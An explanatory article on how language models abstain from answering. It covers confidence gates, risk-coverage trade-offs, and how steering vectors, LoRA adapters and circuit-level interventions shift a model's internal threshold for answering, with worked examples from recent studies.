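# Adjusting a language model's confidence threshold for answering with steering vectors and LoRA adapters

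## What does it mean to gate answers by confidence?

A language model can answer a question or abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". A program around the model can also abstain by withholding the model's answer. Abstaining makes sense when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the formal study of abstention to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on machine character recognition.

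Language models tend to guess, likely in part because of how people test them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but cannot lose one. One way to reduce guessing is to leave the model unchanged, give each answer a confidence score, and release only the answers that score above a threshold. Another is to change the model's computation so that it declines more readily. A steering vector does this by altering the model's activations while it runs, and a LoRA adapter does it with a small set of extra trained weights. An external threshold can reproduce much of the effect of either method, so it is hard to judge what they achieve without first understanding the threshold.

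### Ten answers and a gate

A confidence score is a number that accompanies an answer and should rise with the answer's chance of being correct. It can be, for example, the probability the model assigned to its own words, a number the model states when asked, the agreement among several sampled answers, or the output of a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations). An outer gate is a rule outside the model that releases an answer only if the answer's score reaches a threshold τ.

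Suppose a model has answered ten questions, with the confidence scores below. The last two columns show the result of setting the threshold to each row's score, which releases that row's answer and all those above it.

| Answer | Score | Outcome | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .95 | right | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | .90 | right | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | .85 | right | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | .80 | wrong | 40% | 75% |
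| 5 | .70 | right | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | .60 | right | 60% | 83% |
| 7 | .50 | wrong | 70% | 71% |
| 8 | .40 | wrong | 80% | 63% |
| 9 | .30 | right | 90% | 67% |
| 10 | .20 | wrong | 100% | 60% |

Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, and precision is one minus selective risk. If a system is asked N questions and answers C correctly and E incorrectly, its coverage is (C + E)/N and its selective risk is E/(C + E), as in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). A system that never answers has zero coverage, and its selective risk is undefined because the denominator is zero.

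With the gate at .75, the model answers four of ten questions and gets three right, for 40% coverage and 75% precision. With the gate at .55, it answers six and gets five right, for 60% coverage and 83% precision. The stricter gate has lower coverage and lower precision here. People usually expect a stricter gate to raise precision, and *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) states a hedged version of this: lowering the threshold raises coverage and "usually" raises risk, the share of given answers that are wrong.

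*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that precision never falls as the gate rises if and only if, for any two thresholds a < b, the answers that score between a and b are on average no more accurate than those that score b or higher. A band that breaks this condition is called an inversion zone. The condition follows from the fact that precision at the lower gate is a weighted mean of precision at the higher gate and accuracy in the band between them. In the example, the band from .55 to .75 holds two answers, both right, so precision is 4/6 × 75% + 2/6 × 100% = 83% at the lower gate, compared with 75% at the higher one. Doku concedes that the condition requires little more than that confidence mean what it is supposed to mean. In practice, it can be checked on held-out questions before anyone relies on a gate.

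One error near the top is enough to produce the dip in a sample of ten, so the example is not evidence about real models. But inversions also occur in larger samples, and they can be severe. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) gave 524 test items to each of 20 models, asked each model whether it would keep or withdraw its answer and whether it would bet on it, and combined the two replies into a score from 0 to 3. Selecting answers by this score raised accuracy for most models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, went from 92.7% accuracy at full coverage to 98.7% at 30% coverage. But DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, fell from 85.3% at full coverage to 55.1% at 30% and 11.3% at 10%. It was right on 25.3% of the answers it kept and 98.6% of those it withdrew. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro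 kept nearly everything, and its kept answers were no more accurate than the few it withdrew, so gating on that score could not help. These results come from one test battery and one way of asking, and Cacioli warns that another way of asking might give different results.

### Ranking and calibration

A gate depends on how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, which is called discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ten answers contain six right and four wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUROC is about .79. DeepSeek-R1's AUROC in Cacioli's data was .031, but its score was still informative, since reversing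 the scale gives an AUROC of .969.

Calibration is something else: agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. If a score is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers that score .70 are right. The standard check, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap between mean score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more. Put the ten answers into an upper and a lower half. The upper five have a mean score of .84 and are 80% right; the lower five have a mean of .40 and are 40% right. The error is only .02, which looks excellent, although the score ranks a wrong answer fourth and a right one ninth. (Finer bins would give a much worse figure, but then each bin would hold an answer or two, which is no basis for estimating a rate.)

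For gating, the order of the scores matters more than their values. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, noted that an ideal score only needs to rank predictions and need not be a probability. They also gated a network's predictions on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, using two different scores: the network's highest output probability, and how much the output varied when they switched off parts of the network at random. At 60% coverage, the error was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second. This is a comparison at matched coverage, and without matching coverage a difference in risk is hard to interpret. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, explain why with two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while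 the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers and the second gives more correct ones, but neither fact shows which model abstains better, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

### Adding the same amount to every score

Suppose we add .20 to every score so that the system answers more questions, and keep the gate at .75. The scores now run from 1.15 down to .40, and six of them pass. These are the same six that passed a gate of .55 before the change, because s + .20 ≥ .75 is equivalent to s ≥ .55.

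Adding δ to every confidence score while keeping the threshold at τ releases the same answers as leaving the scores alone and moving the threshold to τ − δ. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies, so a uniform shift only moves the system to another point on the same curve. The same holds for any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, which is why Rabanser and Papernot find that order-preserving recalibration accepts the same answers at each level of coverage. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) proves a version for scores whose sign indicates whether the prediction is correct, where the transformation must also treat positive and negative values symmetrically. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) draws the practical conclusion that recalibrating a score changes where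 to set its threshold but cannot change which of two scores is better.

The shift ruins calibration. A score of 1.15 can't be a probability, and the mean score is now .82 while accuracy is 60%. But the AUROC stays at .79. Capping every score at 1 would do more damage, because the top four answers would tie and no gate could release the three right ones without the wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot advise against recalibrating with histogram bins because bins also create ties. By contrast, they note that temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, can reorder questions slightly and sometimes brings a small gain.

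Improving the curve itself requires a better ranking or better answers. If answers 4 and 5 swapped scores, the wrong one would have .70 and the right one .80, and the gate at .75 would release four answers, all of them right. The result would be the same if the scores stayed as they are but the model had the knowledge to get question 4 right. Either change raises precision from 75% to 100% while coverage stays at 40%, which no shift can do.

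Better ranking can raise precision only up to a limit set by the share of answers that are right. If that share is A, a perfect confidence score, which ranks every right answer above every wrong one, gives 100% precision at any coverage up to A and a precision of A divided by coverage beyond it. Six of the ten answers are right, so precision at 80% coverage can be at most 6/8, or 75%, and reaching 80% would require a seventh right answer. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, recommends checking this limit before working on the confidence score. If the target is above the limit, the remaining options are a more accurate predictor, a longer list of candidate answers or a lower target.

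### From the cost of an error to a threshold

Where the threshold belongs depends on what an error costs. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one cost λ and an abstention earn 0, and let q be the chance that the answer is right. Answering then has an expected value of

q · 1 − (1 − q) · λ = (1 + λ)q − λ.

This is greater than zero, and so better than abstaining, exactly when q > λ/(1 + λ). If an error costs as much as a right answer earns (λ = 1), the threshold is .5. If it costs nine times as much (λ = 9), the threshold is .9. With λ = 0 the threshold is zero and guessing always pays, which is the marking scheme of the nine benchmarks. The formula also runs backwards: a desired threshold p corresponds to a cost of p/(1 − p). Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and its penalty in the instructions of every test, so that a model can know when a guess is worth making. (They list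 a penalty of 2 for a threshold of .75. Their own formula gives 3.)

The derivation uses q, the true chance of being right, but a gate can use only the score. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for training models to abstain, and states that it describes idealised behaviour and guarantees nothing about a trained model. The ten answers show the difference. At λ = 3 the rule puts the gate at .75, where three right answers and one wrong one give a total payoff of 3 − 3 = 0. A gate at .55 would have given 5 − 3 = 2. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* gives a formula that shows why. If the payoffs are 1 − τ for a right answer and −τ for a wrong one, which are the same payoffs on a smaller scale, the average payoff per question is coverage × (precision − τ). At the .75 gate, precision is also .75, so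 the average payoff is zero.

Users often think in terms of a risk tolerance ε, the highest selective risk they will accept, instead of a penalty for errors. The penalty sets a minimum confidence for each answer, while ε limits the average risk over all the answers given, so ε = .20 does not require a gate at .80. If the ten scores are taken at face value as probabilities, the first six average exactly .80. A gate at .60 would therefore meet the tolerance in expectation, even though the sixth answer has a 40% chance of being wrong. A user who considers an error four times as bad as a right answer is good would want that sixth answer withheld. Risk measured on a sample may not hold for later questions, so Geifman and El-Yaniv's method adds a statistical guarantee.

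### Two ways to change the model itself

An outer gate leaves the model unchanged, but a model that can say "I don't know" also chooses whether to answer. Its internal threshold would be the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examines whether models really have such a threshold. If they do, steering vectors and LoRA adapters are two ways to move it.

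Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Between the layers runs the residual stream, a vector of activations that each layer reads and adds to. Steering adds something more:

h' = h + a·v

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is a fixed vector of the same dimension, and a is the strength. The later layers process h' in place of h. The model's weights don't change. A strength of zero gives back the original model, and a negative strength pushes h in the opposite direction. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) obtains v from a pair of opposed prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, by subtracting the second prompt's activations from the first's. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) averages such differences over many pairs.

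LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes weights instead. A transformer's layers consist largely of big matrices that multiply their input. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original matrix W and train a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + γBA

The scale γ sets the strength of the correction. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) writes it as α/r, where α is a constant that the user picks and r is the rank, the narrow dimension that B and A share. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. After training, they can add the product of B and A into W, so the adapted model runs no slower than the original, and subtract it again later.

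A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-8 LoRA adapter for it has only 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 trainable numbers, or one for every 256 in the original, because B is 4096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4096. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates LoRA with the same width and rank. A steering vector for a residual stream of that width has only 4,096 numbers, and an adapter usually covers many matrices, so in practice the adapter has far more capacity to learn complex changes.

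A steering vector shifts every confidence score by the same amount, such as .20, if the score is a weighted sum of the activations at the layer where the vector is added. Adding the vector v with strength a then changes the score from s = w·h + b to s + a(w·v). The added term is the same for every question, so the ranking of questions and the risk–coverage curve stay the same. In a working model, however, nonlinear layers follow. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a fixed vector's effect on the output depends on the state it is added to and the computation that follows. Some questions' scores may therefore shift more than others, and the ranking may get better or worse. A LoRA adapter's effect varies between questions already at the layer where it is applied, because the term it adds to the layer's output, γBAx, depends on the input x.

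### The score, the cutoff and the answer

An intervention may change the score, the cutoff or the answer. Moving an outer gate from .75 to .55 changes only the cutoff. Swapping the scores of answers 4 and 5 changes the score, and getting question 4 right changes the answer. A steering vector or LoRA adapter acts before the model has produced anything, and it can change all three at once.

This makes a before-and-after comparison easy to misread. Suppose a model behaves like the gate at .75, answering four of the ten questions, three of them correctly. After steering, it answers six, five of them correctly. Changing the cutoff alone would produce exactly these figures, so the rise in both coverage and precision doesn't show that the model has become a better judge of its own knowledge.

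Zhang and colleagues offer a way to take such results apart. They write selective risk at coverage c as

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis

where r₀ is the error rate of the original model when it answers everything. G_ans is the number of answers that the intervention corrected, less the number it spoiled, as a share of the questions answered. G_dis is the share of abstentions that fell on questions the original model would have got wrong. For the gate at .75, r₀/c is .4/.4 = 1, G_ans is zero because a gate rewrites nothing, and three of the six withheld answers are wrong, so the risk is 1 − 0 − 1.5 × .5 = .25. At a fixed coverage only the two G terms can differ between methods applied to the same model. Exchanging the two scores raises G_dis, and correcting answer 4 raises G_ans.

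They applied this to TruthRL, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to abstain, on three models and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84% of TruthRL's abstentions fell on questions that the original model got wrong, compared with 59% for a gate based on the original model's raw token probabilities. The gate's figure rose to 85% when it used a stronger score, semantic entropy, which measures how far several sampled answers disagree in meaning. TruthRL still had the lower risk, and its remaining advantage came from its answers, which had improved in all nine combinations of model and question set.

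## Does a model have an internal threshold for answering?

Unlike an outer gate, a model that can reply "I don't know" has no threshold that someone set, and its abstentions might depend on a question's topic or wording rather than on confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, Dharshan Kumaran and four colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a four-phase test of whether confidence drives abstention. Their results support the idea that each model has an internal threshold, because abstention falls smoothly as confidence rises. But the threshold differs widely between models and shifts with the wording of the prompt, and the confidence behind it only moderately predicts whether an answer is right.

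### Measuring confidence before offering a way out

The team adapted SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, into a multiple-choice test with one right answer and three wrong ones of varying plausibility per question. For example, the options for who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 are Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". In phase 1, the models had to pick one of the four options. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 63.7% of the 1,000 test questions right.

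The team measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the option it picked. The raw probabilities were much too high, so the team applied temperature scaling, fitted on another 1,000 questions. This cut GPT-4o's expected calibration error on the test questions from .257 to .037. The AUROC on those questions was .746, well below the .90 that the team reports alongside the calibration.

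Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. To encourage caution, the prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, and added that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, which raised its precision to 69.1%.

The confidence figures came from phase 1, so the option to abstain could not have influenced them. The team used them to predict each abstention with a logistic curve:

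P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C · confidence + β_D · difficulty)

The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives .5 at zero. Difficulty is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs, with the options shuffled, that got the question right (so a high value means an easy question). The internal threshold is the confidence that makes the bracket zero:

T₅₀ = −(β₀ + β_D · difficulty) / β_C

For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the fitted values are β₀ = 2.692, β_C = −5.575 and β_D = −.837. At the average difficulty of .66, the threshold is (2.692 − .837 × .66)/5.575, or about 38%. GPT-4o's threshold is about 77%.

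| Model | Accuracy with no option to abstain | Abstention rate | Precision with the option | Internal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

The precision figures are calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers, which do not match its printed figures for Gemma (60.5%) and Qwen (73.1%). The team also tried Meta's Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

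These thresholds are soft. The paper measures softness by 1/|β_C|, which it calls the policy temperature, and for GPT-4o this is about 20 percentage points. On the fitted curve, GPT-4o's threshold is 77%, but it still abstains 27% of the time at 97% confidence and answers 27% of the time at 57%. An outer gate set at 77% would release every answer at 97% confidence and none at 57%.

Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions far better than any other predictor tested. Its standardised effect was .99, about ten times that of question difficulty, how readily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text, or any measured feature of the question's wording. Difficulty added little once confidence was included (p = .053). The fit was still modest in absolute terms, since confidence alone gave a pseudo-R² of .106, where 0 means no better than using the average abstention rate. The 77% threshold is also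 imprecise, because the published coefficients reproduce it when all the predictors are included but give 56% when confidence is the only one.

### Steering confidence up and down

Phase 2 shows only a correlation between confidence and abstention. To test for causation, the team steered Gemma 3 27B, whose activations can be inspected. For each question, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the phase 2 prompt and computed a margin, which is the probability of the best real option minus the probability of abstaining. They then chose 25 questions with high margins and 25 with low ones. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the groups did not differ in accuracy. Average confidence was .64 in the high group and .29 in the low group.

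The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' mean activations. The team scaled it to 3% of the residual stream's norm, then multiplied it by a strength between 0.5 and 2 in either direction. The added vector's norm was therefore at most 6% of the residual stream's.

Steering changed how often Gemma abstained on 500 held-out questions. Without steering, it abstained on about 28% of them. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, it abstained on 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The effect was largest at layer 31, about halfway through the network.

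Precision changed much less than coverage, falling from 59.2% to 53.7% while coverage rose from 33.5% to 93.0%. Gemma had got 55.1% right in phase 1, when it had to answer everything, so declining two thirds of the questions raised precision by only about four points. Gemma's confidence only weakly predicted whether its answers were right (AUROC .631 on the test questions), so a vector that moves the model along that score cannot be expected to raise precision much.

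### Confidence or cutoff?

Since a uniform rise in confidence releases the same answers as a lower cutoff, the answers alone can't show which of the two steering changed. The team tried to separate them with a mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through each of several intermediate variables. It used two:

M₁ = change in the confidence of the best real option − change in the confidence of abstaining

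M₂ = P(abstain | confidence) with steering − P(abstain | confidence) without steering

M₁ measures how far steering moved probability from abstaining to answering. M₂ compares two fitted curves at the same confidence, so it measures a change in the decision rule. The team estimated how steering strength X changed each variable (a₁ and a₂), and then how both variables and the strength itself predicted abstention:

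logit P(abstain) = c′X + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂

The effect through confidence is a₁b₁ = −.55, which is 67.1% of the total effect of −.82. The effect through the decision rule is a₂b₂ = −.22, or 26.2%, and the remaining direct effect is −.32. The three effects add up to more than the total because the logistic curve is not a straight line, so their percentages don't add up to 100%. After controlling for difficulty, measured by either GPT-4o's accuracy or Gemma's own, the effect through confidence was about 71% of the total.

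The team concludes that steering mostly changes the model's confidence and leaves its internal threshold roughly where it was. On this account, steering towards high confidence makes Gemma more confident in its options, so more questions clear the same threshold. If an outer gate also uses these probabilities, its old threshold no longer has the same meaning after steering.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the percentages make it look, because M₁ is almost the same thing as the outcome. Gemma always output its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than the best real option. M₁ is the change in the gap between those two probabilities, so one would expect it to account for most of the change in abstention. The team also built the vector from questions that differed in this gap, so the vector may encode a tendency to abstain as well as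 a level of confidence.

### Telling the model where the threshold is

In Phase 4, the prompt stated an explicit confidence threshold, T. It told the model to silently estimate the chance, from 0 to 100, that its answer was right. If the estimate was above T, the model was to give the answer. Otherwise, it was to choose option 5, which now meant asking for help. T ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, and each step added about 1.1 points to its precision.

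GPT-4o followed the instruction only loosely. The value of T at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was

T₅₀ = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with confidence in per cent. In a model that followed the instruction exactly, this value would equal the confidence. At 80% confidence GPT-4o's was 46%, so it abstained half the time when told to answer if it was more than 46% sure. Taken at face value, the formula also implies that below 54% confidence GPT-4o would usually abstain even with T set to zero. At the same 80% confidence, the figure was 53.5% for Gemma, 67.1% for Qwen and 75.7% for DeepSeek. All four were more cautious than instructed, by anything from 4 to 34 points, so a threshold written into a prompt is no substitute for measuring what the model does with it.

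Abstention also depended on the prompt's wording. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until T reached 80, and on only about a third above that. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at T = 100, where it should always abstain. The main experiment used the paraphrase that reached 100%. Gemma's phase 4 results therefore describe its behaviour under a prompt chosen because it made Gemma abstain when it should, and an internal threshold is best understood as a property of a model and a prompt together.

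Phase 4 also affects how to interpret the mediation analysis. GPT-4o's confidence from phase 1 and the instructed threshold predicted abstention about equally well, with correlations of −.69 and .63. But when the team used confidence from phase 4, its correlation with abstention was −.91 and the threshold's was only .11. The instruction had already changed the answer probabilities, so the team treats phase 4 confidence as a product of the decision rather than an input to it. M₁ has the same problem because it also relies on probabilities measured while the model could abstain. If an instructed change of cutoff alters those probabilities, a similar change after steering doesn't prove that the cutoff stayed the same.

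### What the threshold applies to

Besides measuring confidence as the probability of the chosen option, the team showed each model its phase 1 answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These verbal ratings were worse than the probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of .53 to .60 against .63 to .75. But in all four models, adding the ratings to the probabilities improved the prediction of abstention. The improvement does not seem to come from hidden information about whether the answer is correct. The team trained a probe to predict correctness from Gemma's activations, and what it found beyond the two confidence measures predicted abstention no better than chance (AUROC .51).

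*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) followed this up with eight models, including four reasoning models, and included some questions without answer options. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no hint that it might later abstain. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Verbal confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of .16 in AUROC. For the non-reasoning models, Kumaran also removed the part of verbal confidence that overlapped with the answer probabilities. The remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC .64) but not correctness (.49).

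The same split appeared inside Gemma 4 31B. A probe on activations recorded just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted with an AUROC of .94 whether the model would later abstain. A probe for correctness reached only .66. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular (cosine −.01). Along the abstention probe's direction, the activations formed two clusters. The smaller contained 15.7% of the cases, close to the 15.3% on which the model abstained. Kumaran built one steering vector from verbal confidence and another from answer probability, and removed from each what it shared with the other. Both still changed how often the model abstained.

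If the choice to answer is already close to yes-or-no inside the model, some of the softness measured in GPT-4o's threshold may only reflect a loose match between that choice and the output probabilities, although nobody has measured the choice inside GPT-4o. A steering vector along the direction of the choice can also change how many questions the model answers while doing almost nothing to favour the ones it would get right.

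### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that produce the choice between answering and abstaining. They studied ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. The right response to half of the questions was to abstain, because they asked about unsolved problems, came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or lacked a document needed to work it out.

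They measured each model's leaning before it had produced a single token. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, and their margin is

Δ = highest logit among answering tokens − highest logit among abstaining tokens

The abstaining tokens are 17 openings such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "I" (as in "I don't know"), and every other token counts as answering. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign agreed with the model's full reply in 97.6% of cases. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of .811, but it was positive on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

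The residual stream is a sum, so the margin can be split into contributions from the components that write to it. These are the attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and the MLP sublayers, which process each position separately. Nguyen and colleagues adapted a method called causal gating to find the components that matter. It works as follows:

1. Screen each model for 72 to 87 promising components, and multiply each one's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1. The model's own weights stay fixed.
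2. Train these multipliers to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
3. Continue the training twice from that point, once with a pressure that pushes all the multipliers towards 1 and once with a pressure that pushes them towards 0.

A component counts as commitment-promoting if its multiplier stays high despite the pressure towards 0, and as abstention-promoting if its multiplier stays low despite the pressure towards 1. Most of the other multipliers follow the pressure. Nguyen and colleagues repeated this from ten random starting points and kept the components that had the same role in at least eight runs. The resulting circuit contained a median of 5.2% of a model's attention heads and MLP sublayers.

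On unanswerable questions, contributions towards answering accumulated through the first 80% of the layers, even when the model went on to abstain. Cases where the model answered and cases where it abstained separated only after that. By 70% of the way through the layers, the models had on average 2.5 components promoting commitment to an answer for each one promoting abstention. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often answer unanswerable questions because the signal to abstain comes late and is too weak to reverse the accumulated contributions towards answering. This would fit the steering results in Gemma 3, where a small push worked best halfway through the network, although the two studies used different models and different kinds of question.

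One example asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The benchmark classifies this as an open research problem, but Llama 3B replied that data sharing and patient engagement could help. Its margin was +7.94. A single MLP sublayer contributed +8.27, and the net contribution from the rest of the model slightly favored abstaining.

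The names "commitment-promoting" and "abstention-promoting" are somewhat misleading, because they depend on whether a component's contribution to the margin is larger on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not on whether it is positive or negative. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a component adds .3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes towards answering in both cases but counts as abstention-promoting, because the training does better without it. By the same rule, a component that did nothing on answerable questions and pushed towards abstaining on unanswerable ones would count as commitment-promoting. This may explain the odd result that removing the commitment-promoting components flipped 31.7% of cases from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. Removing them also lowered the margin's AUROC by .17, compared with .069 when the same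 number of random components were removed.

### Turning the components up

Nguyen and colleagues next multiplied the output of one kind of component or the other. Unlike adding a steering vector, this amplifies a signal that already varies between questions. A false abstention is a failure to answer an answerable question, and a false commitment is an answer to an unanswerable one.

| Components amplified, up to threefold | False abstentions | False commitments |
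|---|---|---|
| None | .320 | .296 |
| Commitment-promoting | .210 | .418 |
| Abstention-promoting | .415 | .197 |

Each change reduced one kind of error and increased the other by about as much. Half of the questions were answerable, so the overall error rate is the average of the two columns. It was 30.8% without amplification, and 31.4% and 30.6% with it. Amplification changed how often the models answered but made them no better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones, as one would expect from moving a cutoff.

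At extreme strengths, the effects were no longer symmetric. Multiplying the commitment-promoting components by 1,000 brought false abstentions close to zero, but multiplying the abstention-promoting ones by 1,000 left false commitments within about two points of where they had started in eight of the ten models. The models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer, so when a component is multiplied by 1,000, the next layer's input points almost entirely in that component's direction. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the commitment directions can produce an answer on their own, while the abstention directions can only correct.

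Damage to the model could also explain these results. Only 17 tokens count as abstaining, so a model disrupted badly enough to favour an arbitrary token would be recorded as answering. Nguyen and colleagues tested each kind of component on the errors it should repair, so in most of the models both tests ended with almost every question recorded as answered, which broken output would also produce. This is less of a concern for the results at up to threefold strength.

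### Reading the circuit from outside

Reading the circuit's activity was more useful than amplifying it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network that used the separate contributions of the circuit's components to predict whether a question was answerable, and made the system abstain when the predicted probability was too low. This is in effect an outer gate that uses a probe's output as its score.

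It chose correctly between answering and abstaining in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 points more than the sign of the model's own margin. False abstentions fell from .320 to .127, and the accuracy figures imply that false commitments also fell, from .296 to about .245. Because both error rates fell, it must have ranked the questions better, not just moved the cutoff. Part of the accuracy gain came from choosing the threshold on held-out questions, since the margin's cutoff was fixed at zero. But AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also rose from .782 to .864.

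The improvement seems to come from the components themselves. A simple logistic regression on the same contributions gained 10.6 points, while the same kind of network trained on randomly chosen components from outside the circuit did no better on average than the margin. Adding the contributions into one number apparently discards information the classifier can use. Without retraining, the classifier also beat the margin by an average of 6.9 points on two other sets of questions. However, it had an advantage over the margin because it was trained on labelled examples of answerable and unanswerable questions.

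All of these scores credit a model for answering an answerable question even if its answer is wrong, so a model could get a perfect score with every answer wrong. Nguyen and colleagues therefore limit their claims to unanswerable questions, and their classifier may not detect when a model is about to get an ordinary factual question wrong. The four-phase study covers ordinary wrong answers, but its models only had to pick from four options, with the option to abstain always listed beside them.

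## How is a steering vector built that makes a model answer more or less often?

Researchers build a steering vector by running a model on questions it should answer and questions on which it should abstain, then subtracting the average activations for the first group from the average for the second. Adding this vector makes the model abstain more often, and subtracting it makes the model answer more often. A fixed vector shifts the model's tendency to abstain by about the same amount on nearly every question, so it mostly acts like a change in the confidence threshold. Some newer methods vary the shift from question to question, which can in principle also improve which questions the model chooses to answer. These methods all require access to the model's activations, so they work on open-weight models but not on closed models available only through an API.

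### The recipe

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, worked with questions about a passage of text. A question was unanswerable if the passage did not contain the answer. One example asks which style of architecture came after Early Gothic, but the passage only covers what came before it. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. They used Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B and four datasets, and built a vector for each combination as follows:

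1. Run the model on 1,200 questions, half of them answerable. Record the residual stream at every layer, at each of the few formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. By then the model has read everything but has not started to answer.
2. At each layer and token position, subtract the mean activation on answerable questions from the mean on unanswerable ones. This gives one candidate vector per layer and position.
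3. Add each candidate to the model's activations on separate validation questions, and keep the one that makes abstaining most likely.
4. Scale the chosen vector to length one, so that the strength a alone sets the size of the push.
5. Try a range of positive and negative strengths, and count abstentions on answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

The score in step 3 is the average log-odds that the reply begins with "un", the first token of "unanswerable":

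ψ = average of log( p_un / (1 − p_un) )

The best candidates all came from near the middle of the network. At full strength, they controlled abstention almost completely:

| Strength a | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Abstention on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |
| +2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |

These are averages over both models and all four datasets. At +2, the models withheld almost every answer, including 95% of those they should have given, so the setting is useless. The way vectors were selected may be part of the cause, because a vector scored higher if it raised abstention on any validation question, answerable or not. Subtracting the rise in abstention on answerable questions from the score would favour a more selective vector.

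In the −2 row, the experiment subtracted the same amount of the vector from the activations for every question, and the model still abstained on about a fifth of the unanswerable ones. The paper calls this ablation, but strictly, removing a direction means deleting each activation's component along it, h' = h − (h·v̂)v̂, where v̂ is the vector scaled to length one. That would subtract a different amount for each question.

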